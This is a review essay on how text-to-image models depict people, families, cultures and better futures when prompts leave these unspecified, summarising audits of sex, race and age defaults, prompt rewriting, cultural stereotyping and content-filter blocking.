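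The models had a lower average breadth than people for all 21 values, which is fairly convincing evidence that they are narrower. The ratio of more than four to one is not a reliable estimate of how much narrower. A fairer test would ask many people to each describe one picture of "a successful person" and then sort their descriptions together with the models' pictures.

### Happy faces and angry faces

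Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested the word "happy" directly and also recorded race. They studied only faces, using prompts such as "A photorealistic portrait of a happy person, front-facing". Other prompts replaced "happy" with "sad", "angry", "surprised", "disgusted" or "fearful", or named no emotion. Eight openly available models, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones, each generated 1,000 portraits per prompt, for a total of 56,000 faces.

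A program called FairFace labelled the faces. The researchers tested it on 40,000 generated faces whose prompts specified the person's sex, race and age. Its labels matched the prompt 99% of the time for sex, 88% for race (using four broad groups) and 71% for age band. Most of the age errors were off by one band.

The models already differed greatly when the prompt named no emotion:

| Model | Developer | Women | Black people | Under 40 |
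|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | Western | 36.0% | 8.8% | 78.5% |
| Proteus | Western | 3.0% | 0.9% | 91.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 17.2% | 13.9% | 97.4% |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | 95.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 82.2% | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 12.7% | 20.1% | 82.1% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46.2% | 0.3% | 93.0% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47.2% | 20.0% | 98.1% |
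| World population (estimate) | | 49.7% | 16.9% | 62.7% |

Compared with the world's population, every model drew too many people under 40, and most drew too many white people. The models showed no consistent skew by sex. SANA drew almost only women and Proteus almost only men, though both come from Western developers. On average, women made up 38% of the Western models' portraits and 47% of the Chinese models', a small gap compared with the differences within each group. Four models per group are too few to rule out a real regional difference, but a model's origin is clearly a poor predictor of the sex of the people it draws.

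Separate counts of women and Black people can also hide a shortage of young Black women. If sex, age and race were independent, Stable Diffusion's overall shares of women, Black people and people under 40 would imply about 23 Black women under 40 in its 1,000 portraits, but it drew 6. By the same calculation, Wan2.1 would have drawn 93. It drew 64, which is still more than their share of the world's population would predict. Wei and colleagues report similar shortfalls for FLUX Schnell and Qwen-Image, but these are only a few portraits each and could be due to chance. The other four models drew almost no Black people.

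Adding an emotion to the prompt changed who appeared as well as their expression. The researchers measured the change with total variation distance, the share of portraits that would have to switch category to match the portraits with no emotion. Averaged over sex, race and age, the distance was 0.17 for "happy", the smallest of the six emotions, and 0.48 for "angry", the largest. Anger changed age the most, raising the share of people aged 40 to 59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. Disgust raised the white share from 49.0% to 81.4% and lowered the Asian share from 26.3% to 2.1%.

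The male share also rose for all four negative emotions. It averaged about 58% when the prompt named no emotion, 73.3% for "fearful" and 73.9% for "sad". The models seem to depict more men, more white people and more middle-aged people for any unpleasant emotion. Common stereotypes don't fully explain this pattern, since people tend to associate sadness and fear with women.

The researchers checked whether an angry frown simply made young faces look older to FairFace, the labelling program. They generated faces with both an age and an emotion in the prompt, and FairFace rarely confused young people with middle-aged ones, whatever the emotion. When they replaced "sad" with "unhappy", the faces again became older, and the mix of sexes and races was nearly the same.

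"Happy" was the only emotion that moved the portraits towards younger people and away from white people. Although the paper's title mentions "happy young women", the word "happy" barely changed the balance of men and women. A model that usually draws men will therefore probably still draw a man when asked for a happy person. Since happiness was the only clearly positive emotion tested, the results can't show whether "proud" or "calm" would have the same effect.

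The language of the prompt can matter more than the emotion. Kolors drew 46.2% women when the prompt was in English but 0.3% when it was in Chinese, although the Chinese wording was equally gender-neutral. The other Chinese models didn't show this drop. An audit using only English prompts would have missed it and rated Kolors as one of the most gender-balanced models.

### Two commercial models with opposite defaults

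All eight of these models are open to download, but many people use closed commercial services instead. Balestri's 3,200 images came from two such services, 1,600 each from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5. The prompts named no quality or emotion, so the images show the defaults before a word like "successful" is added. As noted earlier, Gemini mostly produced women and GPT Image mostly produced men, except when the prompt was "someone".

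The two models were much closer on race. The labelling program classed 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT Image's as white. It classed nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, and 38 people in GPT Image's as Black and 6 as Asian. The models differed more in skin tone. For "a person", 94% of GPT Image's figures fell into the two lightest of six skin types, compared with 28% of Gemini's. The blush that the models often put on women may explain part of this gap, since Gemini's figures were nearly all women.

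GPT Image's people also looked older, with an average estimated age of 31.7 against 26.5 for Gemini. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Balestri estimated the ages with DeepFace, a program that put only 37% of generated faces in the right age band when Wei and colleagues tested it. The gap could also arise partly because DeepFace estimates men's and women's ages differently. For "someone", the only prompt for which both models drew mostly women, the average ages were 29.0 and 28.5. Both models still seem to favour young adults.

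### What the models share

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was also one of the four models in the audit of human values. Balestri found that it drew men only 1% of the time for "a person". In the values audit, men made up 86.7% of the four models' pictures of "a creative person". Even if the other three models drew only men, Gemini would have had to draw men at least 47% of the time to produce that average. By the same reasoning, men made up at least 39% of its pictures for the negative prompts. The two teams used different labelling programs, and Balestri added the word "photorealistic" to the prompt, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. A model's default for an unspecified person can therefore be a poor guide to what it draws when the prompt names a quality.

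The shift towards men for negative words is one of the better-supported patterns, because it appears for both personal qualities and emotions. The two tests are not fully independent, since both included Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Qwen-Image, but their other models were different. The preference for young adults is even more widespread. It appears in all eight open models that Wei and colleagues tested, whichever population they used for comparison, and probably in both commercial ones.

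Most of the models also favour white people, but about 90% of the people Hunyuan-DiT drew were Asian when the prompt named no emotion. The evidence for offices and solitary figures comes from only four models, and the office default is much stronger in some of them than in others. The sex of the people drawn varies most of all. SANA, Hunyuan-DiT and Gemini don't draw people as men by default, and whether GPT Image does depends on whether the prompt says "an individual" or "someone".

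## Which families and cultures appear when none is named?

Audits of how image models depict ideal people mostly use prompts for one person at a time, so they reveal little about which households a model draws or in which country.

In 2023, Federico Bianchi, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues ran an early test of everyday prompts. They found stereotypes in pictures from Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E even when the prompts mentioned no demographic group, according to *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Kalluri later told Science News Explores, for *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, that none of the family pictures in her research seemed to show two mothers or two fathers. She gave no count, and newer models have since replaced the ones her team used.

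Porikli and Porikli (2025), in *Hidden Bias in the Machine*, made families a separate category. They wrote prompts on 160 topics, from jobs to religion, and generated more than 16,000 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1. For comparison, they collected 8,000 Google image search results for the same prompts. Human annotators labelled the apparent race, sex, age and build of the people shown.

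For positive descriptions such as "a loving family", 90% of the pictures from each model showed white people. For negative descriptions such as "a divorced family", the white share fell to 29% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while the Latino share rose from 0% to 40% and the East Asian share from 7% to 19%. In Flux-1, the white share was 95%. The paper's text emphasises the shift away from white families, but only Stable Diffusion 1.5, the older model, showed it. Flux-1's family percentages are all multiples of five, so they may come from as few as twenty pictures, in which case the gap between 90% and 95% is a single picture.

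Older people received 29% of the age labels in Stable Diffusion's positive family pictures. The researchers didn't record who appeared with whom, so the older people could be grandparents living with their grandchildren or retired couples on their own.

### Couples

In *Exclusive Flux*, Vonderhaar, Taylor and colleagues (2025) recorded who appeared together, though mainly for couples. They used Fluxmania V, a variant of Flux that they credit to "Adel_AI" rather than to Flux's developer, so their results may not hold for the original model. They generated 160 images per prompt. For "A photo taken with a Nikon Z9 of a romantic couple", 96.9% of the images showed a man and a woman, 3.1% showed two women, and none showed two men.

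Adding "with their family" lowered the share of mixed-sex couples to 88.8%, mostly because 7.5% of the pictures now showed either one adult or more than two. Nationality made almost no difference. The share was 95.6% for Moroccan couples and 98.1% for Dutch couples, although Morocco punishes same-sex relationships with prison and the Netherlands is among the more accepting countries. Even at a Pride parade, three-quarters of the couples were a man and a woman.

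Whether 97% is too high depends on the reference distribution. Same-sex couples are a small minority in national statistics too, so an auditor who used those might find little wrong with 3%, except that all of it was women. But no reference is needed to judge what happened when the prompt asked for a same-sex couple and the model drew something else:

| Couple requested | Images showing that couple | Images showing a man and a woman |
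|---|---|---|
| "gay couple" | 79.4% (two men) | 17.5% |
| "lesbian couple" | 74.4% | 24.4% |
| "two male-presenting people" | 48.8% | 48.1% |
| "same-sex couple" | 13.8% | 82.5% |
| "same-gender couple" | 5.0% | 92.5% |
| "non-binary couple" | 3.8% | 85.6% |

The prompt for a "same-sex couple" mostly produced pornographic pictures of a man and a woman, probably because the model responded to the word "sex" by itself. To get a same-sex couple, users had to know that "gay" usually worked and that the more formal "same-gender" almost never did.

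### Households that auditors have not counted

Researchers have hardly studied other kinds of household. Vonderhaar and colleagues put single adults in the same category as groups of three or more, so their figures can't show how often a single parent appears. Porikli and Porikli included divorced families but labelled only the people in them. Neither team counted how often "a family" spans three generations or has no children.

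The evidence doesn't cover disabled family members either. Kalluri's group ran the closest test. They asked DALL-E for a disabled person leading a meeting and got a visibly disabled person watching someone else lead. An auditor could easily fill many of these gaps by generating a few hundred pictures of "a happy family" and counting the adults, children and apparent generations in each. Disability would be harder to count because much of it is invisible in a picture.

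Roland Meyer, a media scholar at Ruhr University Bochum, told Science News Explores that image generators tend to produce "a strange kind of 1950s middle-class suburbia". The example was a DALL-E 3 illustration of a beaming family around a dinner table. This is one scholar's observation, not a measurement. Meyer also noticed that DALL-E seemed to add phrases such as "Black father" or "Asian mother" when he asked for a family. These additions vary the parents' race but still give the family a father and a mother.

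A prompt also leaves open how the members of a household treat one another. In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this with scenes such as "a family setting the rules for their home", which doesn't specify whether the parents decide alone. They used six scales that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede developed to compare national cultures, including how readily people accept unequal authority and whether they put the individual or the group first. They ran 160 scenes per scale, or 960 in all, through six recent image systems. Three AI models checked each picture for visible evidence of either end of the scale, and a picture counted as supporting one end if at least two of them agreed.

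The score for each scale is

S = (n_A − n_B) / (n_A + n_B + n_both)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of pictures that support only one end, and n_both is the number that support both. If 60 pictures support only equality, 20 only hierarchy and 20 both, the score is 0.4 towards equality.

All six systems drew parents and children making the rules together. Across all the scenes, the images leaned towards equality, individual independence, care over competition, long-term thinking, and enjoyment over restraint. On the sixth scale, how far people try to avoid uncertainty, two versions of the method produced opposite results. In a small human check, five reviewers looked at 20 images, and the main method's labels matched their majority view about 80% of the time.

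Many people would like these pictures of families making decisions together, but parents who think adults should set the rules would rarely see their own view of family life in them. This pattern may have little to do with culture, since showing people smiling and listening to each other is a standard way to make any scene look pleasant.

### Blocked pictures

Safety filters can also keep some couples and bodies out of generated images. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) ran 161 prompts on five systems, mostly for stigmatized people or situations. The systems blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts. Four of the five refused "a breastfeeding baby" outright, and none produced a correct picture of a person giving birth. Three blocked "a non-monogamous person", while all five accepted "a mafia boss". Two generated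 pictures of "an obese person" and then withheld them as unsuitable.

Each of these prompts returned thousands of results in Google's image search, so the subjects of the missing pictures weren't rare. The researchers didn't repeat the prompts with different seeds, and developers have since replaced the systems, so the study is better evidence of how filters can go wrong than of what they block today.

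A filter may also block some groups more than others without any rule about those groups. In the pictures from Vonderhaar and colleagues, 54% of the men in male couples were partly or fully nude, compared with 15% of the men in mixed couples. A nudity filter applied to that model's output would discard far more pictures of male couples than of mixed couples. The two percentages come from different mixes of prompts, so the gap for a given prompt could be smaller.

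### Homes, weddings and breakfasts

When the prompt doesn't name a country, the surroundings often look North American or European. In Porikli and Porikli's test of Stable Diffusion 1.5, every wedding had a Western setting, as did 94% of funerals and holidays. About 83% of the pictures for prompts about religion, such as "a place of worship", had Christian symbols. Both models they tested put 99% of "beautiful", "peaceful" and similarly attractive places in the West. Google's image search results for the same prompts were much more varied, with 62% Western places, 30% Asian and 8% Middle Eastern.

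Prompts with negative words produced fewer Western-looking scenes. For prompts such as "a slum" or "an underdeveloped area", only 33% of Stable Diffusion's pictures looked Western, while 37% looked African. Flux-1 showed a similar trend. The Western setting therefore appears most reliably when the user asks for something good, as in pictures of ideals.

Kalluri's group found the same tendency in ordinary objects. Stable Diffusion's doors and kitchens usually looked like those in an American suburb. The group also found that a model's numerical representations of doors with no stated location were closer to those of North American doors than to those of Asian or African ones.

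Food has had less attention. In workshops that Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025) ran for *Back to the Communities*, participants found that Google's Gemini almost always responded to "standard breakfast" with bacon and eggs. Most of them objected. Some accepted that a model needs a default when the request is vague, but didn't see why it should always be a Western one.

Part of this default can enter during prompt expansion. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied this step in DALL-E 3, GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", with twenty on each of several subjects, including family structures, relationships and housing. They submitted each prompt once in English without naming a country, then again in 31 combinations of language and place, such as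 "a living room in Italy" in Italian.

The effect of naming a place was measured by turning the rewritten prompts with and without it into lists of numbers and taking one minus their cosine similarity. This distance is 0 for texts with the same meaning and grows as their meanings diverge. In all three systems, the rewritten prompt for the United States was closest to the one with no country, at 0.21 to 0.31, followed by the one for the United Kingdom. The one for Finland, prompted in Finnish, was furthest, at up to 0.47.

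American and British prompts had an advantage because they were in English, like the prompts that named no country. But language can't be the whole explanation, because Germany came third with prompts in German, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were in English.

### When the user names a country

A user in Helsinki who doesn't want an American kitchen can add "in Finland" to the prompt, but the rewriting step then tends to add snow, pines and birches, even when the prompt is about advertising, politics or family life. Urman and colleagues found "alps", "chalet" and "fondue" for Switzerland, "sombrero" and "mariachi" for Mexico, and "pyramid" and "sphinx" for Egypt.

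They scored this "flattening" by averaging the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the country and the share of prompts that receive at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. If 20% of the added words are distinctive and 90% of prompts receive one of the top ten, the score is 0.55. GPT-Image reached that score for Finland with Swedish prompts. In the Swiss and Nordic cases, at least one of the top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of prompts.

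The team tested whether these words change the pictures by giving both the original and the rewritten prompts to two models that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos and the outback were distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only when the prompts had been rewritten. India was a partial exception, because the models drew bindis and dhotis from the original prompts too, and rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. This is strong evidence that rewriting can introduce stereotypes, but the main test covered only four English-speaking contexts and only OpenAI's rewriting.

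Some local detail is reasonable, because a user who names Finland presumably wants the image to look Finnish. But the same prompt can also be a request for an ordinary Finnish dinner, which may look much like a dinner anywhere else. For people outside the default, naming the country is often the only obvious way to get their own surroundings, but it also produces a postcard version of them.

Naming a country can also change how the people in an image behave. When Lyu, Yao and colleagues asked Google's Nano Banana 2 for an image of a guest meeting a host of higher status, it drew the two talking face to face. When the setting was China, it drew the guest bowing slightly and holding out a gift with both hands to an older man in a Zhongshan suit, a formal style from the early twentieth century.

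Image models may also refuse to produce a picture when the prompt names a country. Urman and colleagues retried each refused prompt up to five times. Imagen 4 blocked none, but DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image still blocked some, disproportionately political scenes set in non-Western or authoritarian countries.

### What people make of pictures of their own culture

Kiden and colleagues first planned a universal checklist of cultural features, but specialists in their workshops persuaded them that people from each culture should judge the pictures. The project involved 59 people from 19 countries. For the main evaluation, the researchers used Gemini to make 312 images, three for each of 13 prompts in eight countries, on themes such as a family, a home, a breakfast or a birthday party. A team member from each country and two or three others from the same culture then rated the images.

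The raters saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the images and found about half of those demeaning. The birthday images were the worst. Those of Irish birthdays had shamrocks and leprechaun hats, and Irish families were often shown with alcoholic drinks. In five of the eight groups, raters complained that the clothes were too patterned or festive for daily life. The images also mixed up neighbouring cultures. The Kazakh group found Uzbek, Mongolian and Russian elements, and a German-speaking Swiss rater objected to Bavarian lederhosen that the French-speaking Swiss raters had accepted.

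People reacted very differently to being stereotyped. Ugandan raters called 60% of their images demeaning, partly because Gemini drew rural poverty even when the prompt named Kampala, the capital. Swiss raters found a stereotype in every image but called none demeaning, since the pictures matched the idealised image that Switzerland promotes to tourists. A stereotype seems to hurt less when it is flattering and the people it depicts helped create it.

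With only three or four raters per country, these percentages are rough. Agreement within some groups was also low. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance, it averaged 0.53 among the Pakistani raters, 0.01 among the South Koreans and −0.06 among the Nigerians. Two Nigerian men rated one portrait well, but the only woman in the group, who was also the only one still living in Nigeria, called it demeaning. The researchers noticed that Gemini returned suspiciously similar images for similar prompts, possibly because it reused earlier work, so three images may understate its range.

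*Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (Van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted for Google between September 2024 and January 2025, with 5,629 respondents in 13 countries. When respondents chose the three parts of identity most important to their culture, 48% included religion or tradition, 39% family, 36% nationality and 34% ethnicity or tribe. The share choosing ethnicity or tribe ranged from 12% in Italy to 74% in Indonesia. An audit that records only nationality, or only skin tone, would therefore miss much of what people consider their culture.

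The survey also asked whether any aspect of the respondent's culture should never appear in AI tools. The share who said yes ranged from 23% in Mexico to 43% in Cameroon, where only 56 people took part. Prayers, sacred objects and historical traumas were typical examples, and one German respondent wanted no pictures of people at all. No country had a majority for yes, and in eight of the thirteen countries more people said no than yes, so the figures don't support the paper's claim of a "significant global consensus".

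Respondents also considered inaccurate results more harmful than no result. That seems to favour refusing when a model can't depict a group accurately, and some of the workshop participants suggested this for small communities. But refusing would still leave people without the pictures they need. A man from Myanmar told Kiden and colleagues that he had tried almost every AI platform and never got a picture that looked Rohingya, however exactly he described it.

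### Does the language of the prompt matter?

*Where Culture Fades* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that prompts in languages other than English frequently produced pictures that were culturally neutral or leaned towards English-speaking cultures. Lyu, Yao and colleagues found that the prompt's language had little effect on the broader values in a scene. Switching from English to Chinese moved no scale by more than 0.09 on average and reversed none of the systems' leanings. Hindi and Thai made about as little difference in the three commercial systems that could handle them.

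In *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result. They tested seven models on prompts combining 171 cultures with 14 languages and found that the language of a prompt can override the culture it names. A Chinese prompt for a Mexican family, for example, might produce people who look Chinese. The two findings are compatible if language changes how people and places look but not how the people treat each other. The choice of models probably matters too. Only three of the seven officially supported languages other than English, and a model that barely understands a prompt may respond to little more than the prompt's language.

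In the four Chinese models that Wei and colleagues tested, switching the prompts from English to Chinese changed the mix of people only modestly, except that women nearly disappeared from Kolors's images.

### Is the default simply Western?

In the results on prompt rewriting, "American, or close to it" describes the default better than "Western" does. The version that named no country was closest to the one for the United States, followed by Britain and Germany. Switzerland and Finland are also Western, but their prompts were flattened the most, while Romania's were among the least flattened. Irish raters also saw their country turned into a theme party.

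The results on behaviour are similar. In the tests by Lyu, Yao and colleagues, setting an English prompt in the United States changed no scale by more than 0.06 on average, as if the pictures had already been set there. Moving the scene from the United States to China shifted the scores by 0.31 towards hierarchy and by 0.22 away from individualism. Most systems still leaned the same way on every scale, so even pictures set in China usually showed equality more than hierarchy. Hofstede's country scores for acceptance of unequal authority are 80 out of 100 for China and 40 for the United States, but these are national averages from surveys and don't establish what a picture of a Chinese family should look like.

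The default also varies by model. Hunyuan-DiT, for example, draws mostly Asian faces. But faces don't reliably indicate the rest of the scene, since a model could put an Asian family in an American suburb. The strongest evidence on scenery comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, both Western models, and the evidence on rewriting comes only from OpenAI and Google. Nobody has run a comparable test of the homes, weddings and breakfasts that Hunyuan-DiT or Kolors draws when the prompt names no country.

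## What do models show when asked for a better society or future?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic audit of prompts such as "a utopia", "an ideal society" or "a better future". The evidence comes from informal tests, workshops and studies of particular themes such as climate change, wild landscapes and city streets. Several of these used fewer than twenty pictures, and most used models that developers have since replaced.

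In a student project, *Evaluating How Well Open-Source AI Models Interpret Written Prompts*, Pysher (2024) took criteria for "utopian" cities from futuristic and nostalgic writing about utopias, gave them to the image service Playground AI, and scored how well the pictures met them. This measures whether a model can follow a description of utopia, but not what it draws without one.

An auditor would want to know who appears in a picture of a better society, what differs from today (such as technology, nature or buildings), and what stays the same (such as work, property, family life or political power). Existing studies offer a fair amount of evidence about the changes, some about the people, and very little about what stays the same.

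### Ideal neighbourhoods and streets

The most direct test collected only 14 pictures. For *Composing New Urban Futures with AI*, Littlefield gave the image service Midjourney the prompt "ideal neighborhood. photorealistic." once a day for 14 days in 2023. Midjourney returned four pictures each time, and Littlefield always kept the first, which avoided favoring the most striking ones.

All 14 pictures showed large, well-kept houses on a residential street that looked American, or possibly Canadian. Every street had cars, but only one picture showed people using the street or pavement. None included shops, flats, buses or trams, and only one had a city skyline in the background. Only six had pavements that someone with a wheelchair or pushchair could use without obstruction.

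All fourteen images showed a suburb, but a model that drew something else 19% of the time would still produce fourteen suburbs in a row about once in twenty tries. The American spelling of "neighborhood" may also be part of the reason the streets were in the United States.

Littlefield also sees racial exclusion in the pictures, because they resemble the suburbs that American housing policy once reserved largely for white families. They do look like those suburbs, but only one picture includes people, so the set can't show who lives there. The pictures are better evidence about property and transport, since they show an ideal neighbourhood of big private houses whose residents seem to get around by car.

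Adding other ideas to the prompt changed the scene a lot. In prompts to Midjourney and DALL-E 3, Littlefield combined neighbourhoods with "Afrofuturism" (an artistic movement that imagines Black futures), "design for women" and "agricultural urbanism". The new pictures had pedestrians, cyclists, playgrounds and blocks of flats, but also clichés of their own, such as stereotypically feminine colours for "design for women" and an expensive-looking version of city farming.

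Villani and Aly tested prompts that explicitly asked for fewer cars in *GenAI Street Experiments*. In autumn 2024, 116 students on their urban design course at University College Dublin generated pictures of "street experiments", which temporarily turn roads over to people. They worked in small groups, made 9 to 16 images per prompt, and each chose three of four image services, including Microsoft's Bing Image Creator.

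The published findings come mainly from one student's report, which covers five prompts on three services. The student repeatedly saw greenery, benches, pedestrian areas and Western-looking design, but no elderly or disabled people. The benches and greenery are weak evidence of a default, because one prompt described a parklet (a parking space converted for public use) as typically including seating and greenery. The absence of elderly and disabled people is stronger evidence, at least for age, because no prompt ruled them out.

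### Iranian schoolgirls in 2040

Fazelpour and Magnani chose Iran, where people were already contesting the country's future. In 2022, protesters in the "Woman, Life, Freedom" movement challenged the mandatory hijab law and wider restrictions on women's rights. Schoolgirls were central to the protests.

The two researchers used ChatGPT to ask DALL-E for variations on "Iranian girls standing in front of their school in 2040". The pictures contained holographic tablets, drones, green architecture and high-tech uniforms. The girls still wore hijabs, and nothing suggested that boys and girls now went to school together.

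The language model that expanded the prompts supplied much of this before DALL-E drew anything. Neither original request mentioned clothing, but one expanded prompt describes self-cleaning uniforms and hijabs with interactive displays for lessons. Another describes "modern and stylish hijabs" that combine tradition with futuristic fashion, and drones that handle both security and deliveries.

Fazelpour and Magnani describe this as an informal test, not a systematic audit or a criticism of one model, and they don't claim to know the cause. Their prompt specified a year rather than a better society, so the pictures could be read as a forecast that the law will still be in force in 2040.

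The evidence about dress is stronger than that about single-sex schooling, because the prompt specified girls, and a picture of some girls outside a mixed school could look the same. A picture also can't show that the hijab is compulsory, though it suggests this if every girl wears one. Running the same prompt with no year, with "a better 2040" and with other countries would show how much of the pattern comes from the date and how much from the word "Iranian".

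Even so, the example shows that a picture of progress can leave out the change people are demanding. The protesters wanted a different law, but the pictures showed better equipment. Fazelpour and Magnani worry that seeing pictures like these repeatedly could narrow what people can imagine for their society, which they call aspirational harm.

### Climate solutions and wild land

Researchers have studied images of climate change more, but mostly images of the problem. *How Does GenAI “See” Climate Change* (O'Neill, White and colleagues, 2025) examined whether ChatGPT, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Microsoft Copilot and an image generator from the photo agency Getty could illustrate news stories. The seven topics were climate change, flooding, heatwaves, migration, net zero, nature and COP26, the 2021 United Nations climate conference.

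*Getting the Picture* (O'Neill, 2025) describes three kinds of prompt for each topic. The simple prompt was a keyword, such as "climate change". The detailed prompt added a style, a place and a date, as in "an award-winning newspaper photograph depicting flooding in the UK in 2024". The story prompt was the first five paragraphs of a BBC article.

O'Neill and colleagues found substantial barriers to producing meaningful pictures for climate stories. They also say such pictures might hold back more ambitious action. The study provides little evidence about better futures in general, because only net zero, the point at which a country removes as much greenhouse gas as it emits, is clearly a goal.

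*Myth-making machines* (Darge, 2025), a master's thesis at Lund University, comes closer to this question because it includes solutions. Darge analysed 960 images of the causes, impacts and solutions of climate change from GPT-4o, Ideogram and Imagen, looking for recurring visual elements. The patterns largely fitted "ecological modernisation", the view that cleaner technology and better management can solve environmental problems within the present economic system. When Darge looked for images that challenged this view, only GPT-4o could produce strong ones.

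This is the largest set of images in any of these studies, and it supports the idea that models tend to draw technical solutions. It is weaker evidence that they favour the present economy, because a solar panel on a roof would look the same whether a household, a cooperative, the state or an energy company owned it.

Rewilding is an ideal that some people campaign for. It means letting natural processes take over land again, often after bringing back lost species. On 18 and 19 August 2025, Wartmann and Cary (2026), in *Digital nature in the AI era*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepAI to show what rewilding looks like in Scotland and in England. Each chatbot made one picture per country, for a total of eight.

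None of the eight pictures contained a person, a building, a fence or a footpath. The Scottish pictures all combined mountains with water, while the wider English views had gentle hills, wildflowers and a winding river. Deer with impressive antlers, foxes, ponies and a Highland cow stood in attractive light. No picture showed anything hunting, dying or rotting, although predation and decay are part of what rewilding is meant to restore.

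The two University of Aberdeen geographers compared these pictures with 4,667 images from the websites and Instagram accounts of nine British rewilding organisations. The organisations also preferred scenic views and appealing animals, but their pictures included some people, mainly landowners, volunteers, scientists, schoolchildren and hikers. People who live in these places rarely appeared in their homes. The chatbots' pictures were therefore close to the organisations' own ideal, but without the few people the organisations showed.

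Wartmann and Cary object to this emptiness on political grounds. Many British landscapes have few people partly because earlier landowners and authorities pushed them out, so an empty glen is not simply nature left alone. Presenting it as the goal suggests that nobody needs to live there.

Eight pictures are too few to estimate how often people appear, and the word "rewilding" suggests land with less human activity. The prompt "the countryside in a better future" would be a fairer test. When the researchers asked ChatGPT why its English picture had no people, it answered that rewilding images usually focus on landscapes and wildlife. That is a reasonable guess, but a chatbot's explanation of its own picture is not evidence of how it made the picture.

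### What workshop participants wanted

Workshops let organisers compare a picture with what people had in mind before they saw it. For *Visualising Positive Climate Futures with AI*, the design research firm STBY ran a workshop in Amsterdam and turned participants' ideas into prompts for DALL-E 3. Participants described communities that share resources, look after one another, move away from consumerism and big technology companies, and revive older knowledge.

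Prompts with the word "future" tended to produce shiny architecture and futuristic vehicles, and STBY got a wider range of pictures when it left the word out. Some participants wanted to keep existing buildings, but DALL-E 3 kept drawing new ones. Others imagined farms with many crops growing together, but the pictures still showed crops in rows, even after specific requests to change them. STBY was pleased with the exercise overall and found the pictures gave people something concrete to discuss.

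Dutch students got similar results, though partly because of their assignment. In *AI images for dreaming or ghosting?*, Chambers describes a class at Utrecht University in which each student chose an emerging technology and made a utopian and a dystopian picture of 2060. The utopias typically had sunny skies and glowing blue devices, and the dystopias were often almost the same picture with bad weather and broken machines. Because the students were asked to imagine a technology, its prominence in their pictures isn't evidence of what models depict by default.

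Nearly a quarter of the images contained no recognisable people, and 85% of the rest showed only white people. Some of this skew may come from the students, who revised their prompts several times, although the class had already discussed this bias.

One group's utopia showed corn growing in water, with giant corn-shaped towers to turn the crop into fuel. The students explained that this would save farmland and supply green energy, and accepted that some water life would die out. Chambers found that students usually made small changes to an early picture and then invented a story to explain it. The next year, Chambers had students read the critique first, throw away their initial images and work out the social consequences of their technology before making new images. Some of the results were more nuanced, but once the students had their pictures, they again drifted towards writing stories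 to explain them.

Lawal reports in *Research Review* on a Greenpeace event in Jakarta where participants described the future they wanted in twelve words. Midjourney turned the words into pictures, which Greenpeace projected on public screens. The researcher Ella Muncie later studied hundreds of images from the campaign and more than 500 of its documents. She found that many of the pictures looked like Western skylines or fantasy cities, even when the prompts were culturally specific. The cities also seemed oddly empty, and Indigenous people appeared in romanticised scenes.

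Most participants, however, gave a different account from Greenpeace's. They thought the pictures showed exactly what they had imagined. Muncie attributes their enthusiasm to the novelty of the technology. She may be right, but only the participants know what they imagined, and people in Jakarta, which already has many skyscrapers, might well picture more of them.

Epstein, Schroeder and Newman (2022), in *When happy accidents spark creativity*, asked people more carefully whether the pictures matched what they had imagined. At an MIT Media Lab event in October 2021, participants worked in pairs to combine two of twenty subjects, such as government, money, family and energy, into a vision of utopia. The researchers used VQGAN+CLIP, an early image generator, to turn the 32 resulting visions into pictures, and interviewed ten participants several months later.

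Nine of the ten participants could pick out their own picture from a set of four, but seven said it differed partly or substantially from what they had imagined. One had asked for public views of the ocean and got people on something like a beach, with no ocean. Most still said the surprises gave them new ideas. The pictures came from VQGAN+CLIP, which is long obsolete, so the rate of mismatches is only of historical interest.

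The visions are still useful evidence of how much people's ideals vary. Some participants wanted local economies and traditional medicine, while others wanted wind turbines and futuristic spacesuits. Epstein and colleagues add that people who imagine utopias seldom ask, "A utopia for whom?"

### Old houses, new towers and missing institutions

The workshops and small tests suggest that "ideal" may make pictures look older, while "future" may make them look more futuristic. The "ideal neighborhood" prompt didn't mention the future, and Midjourney produced streets of houses in a style from around 1900. Adding "future" to prompts for DALL-E 3 produced new towers and vehicles. Chambers also mentions an experiment by the artist Eryk Salvaggio, who asked for the future as people had imagined it in four historical periods. The pictures were much alike, with hovering cylinders and people gazing at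 cityscapes. If larger tests show the same pattern, a model's pictures of a "better future" may depend more on the word "future" than on any idea of what is better.

Evidence about who appears in these images is less complete. Some pictures of suburbs, wild land and imagined cities show few or no people. Only the Utrecht class gives a figure for the apparent race of the people in its images of the future. None of these studies counted how often images of a better society include children, old people or more than one kind of household.

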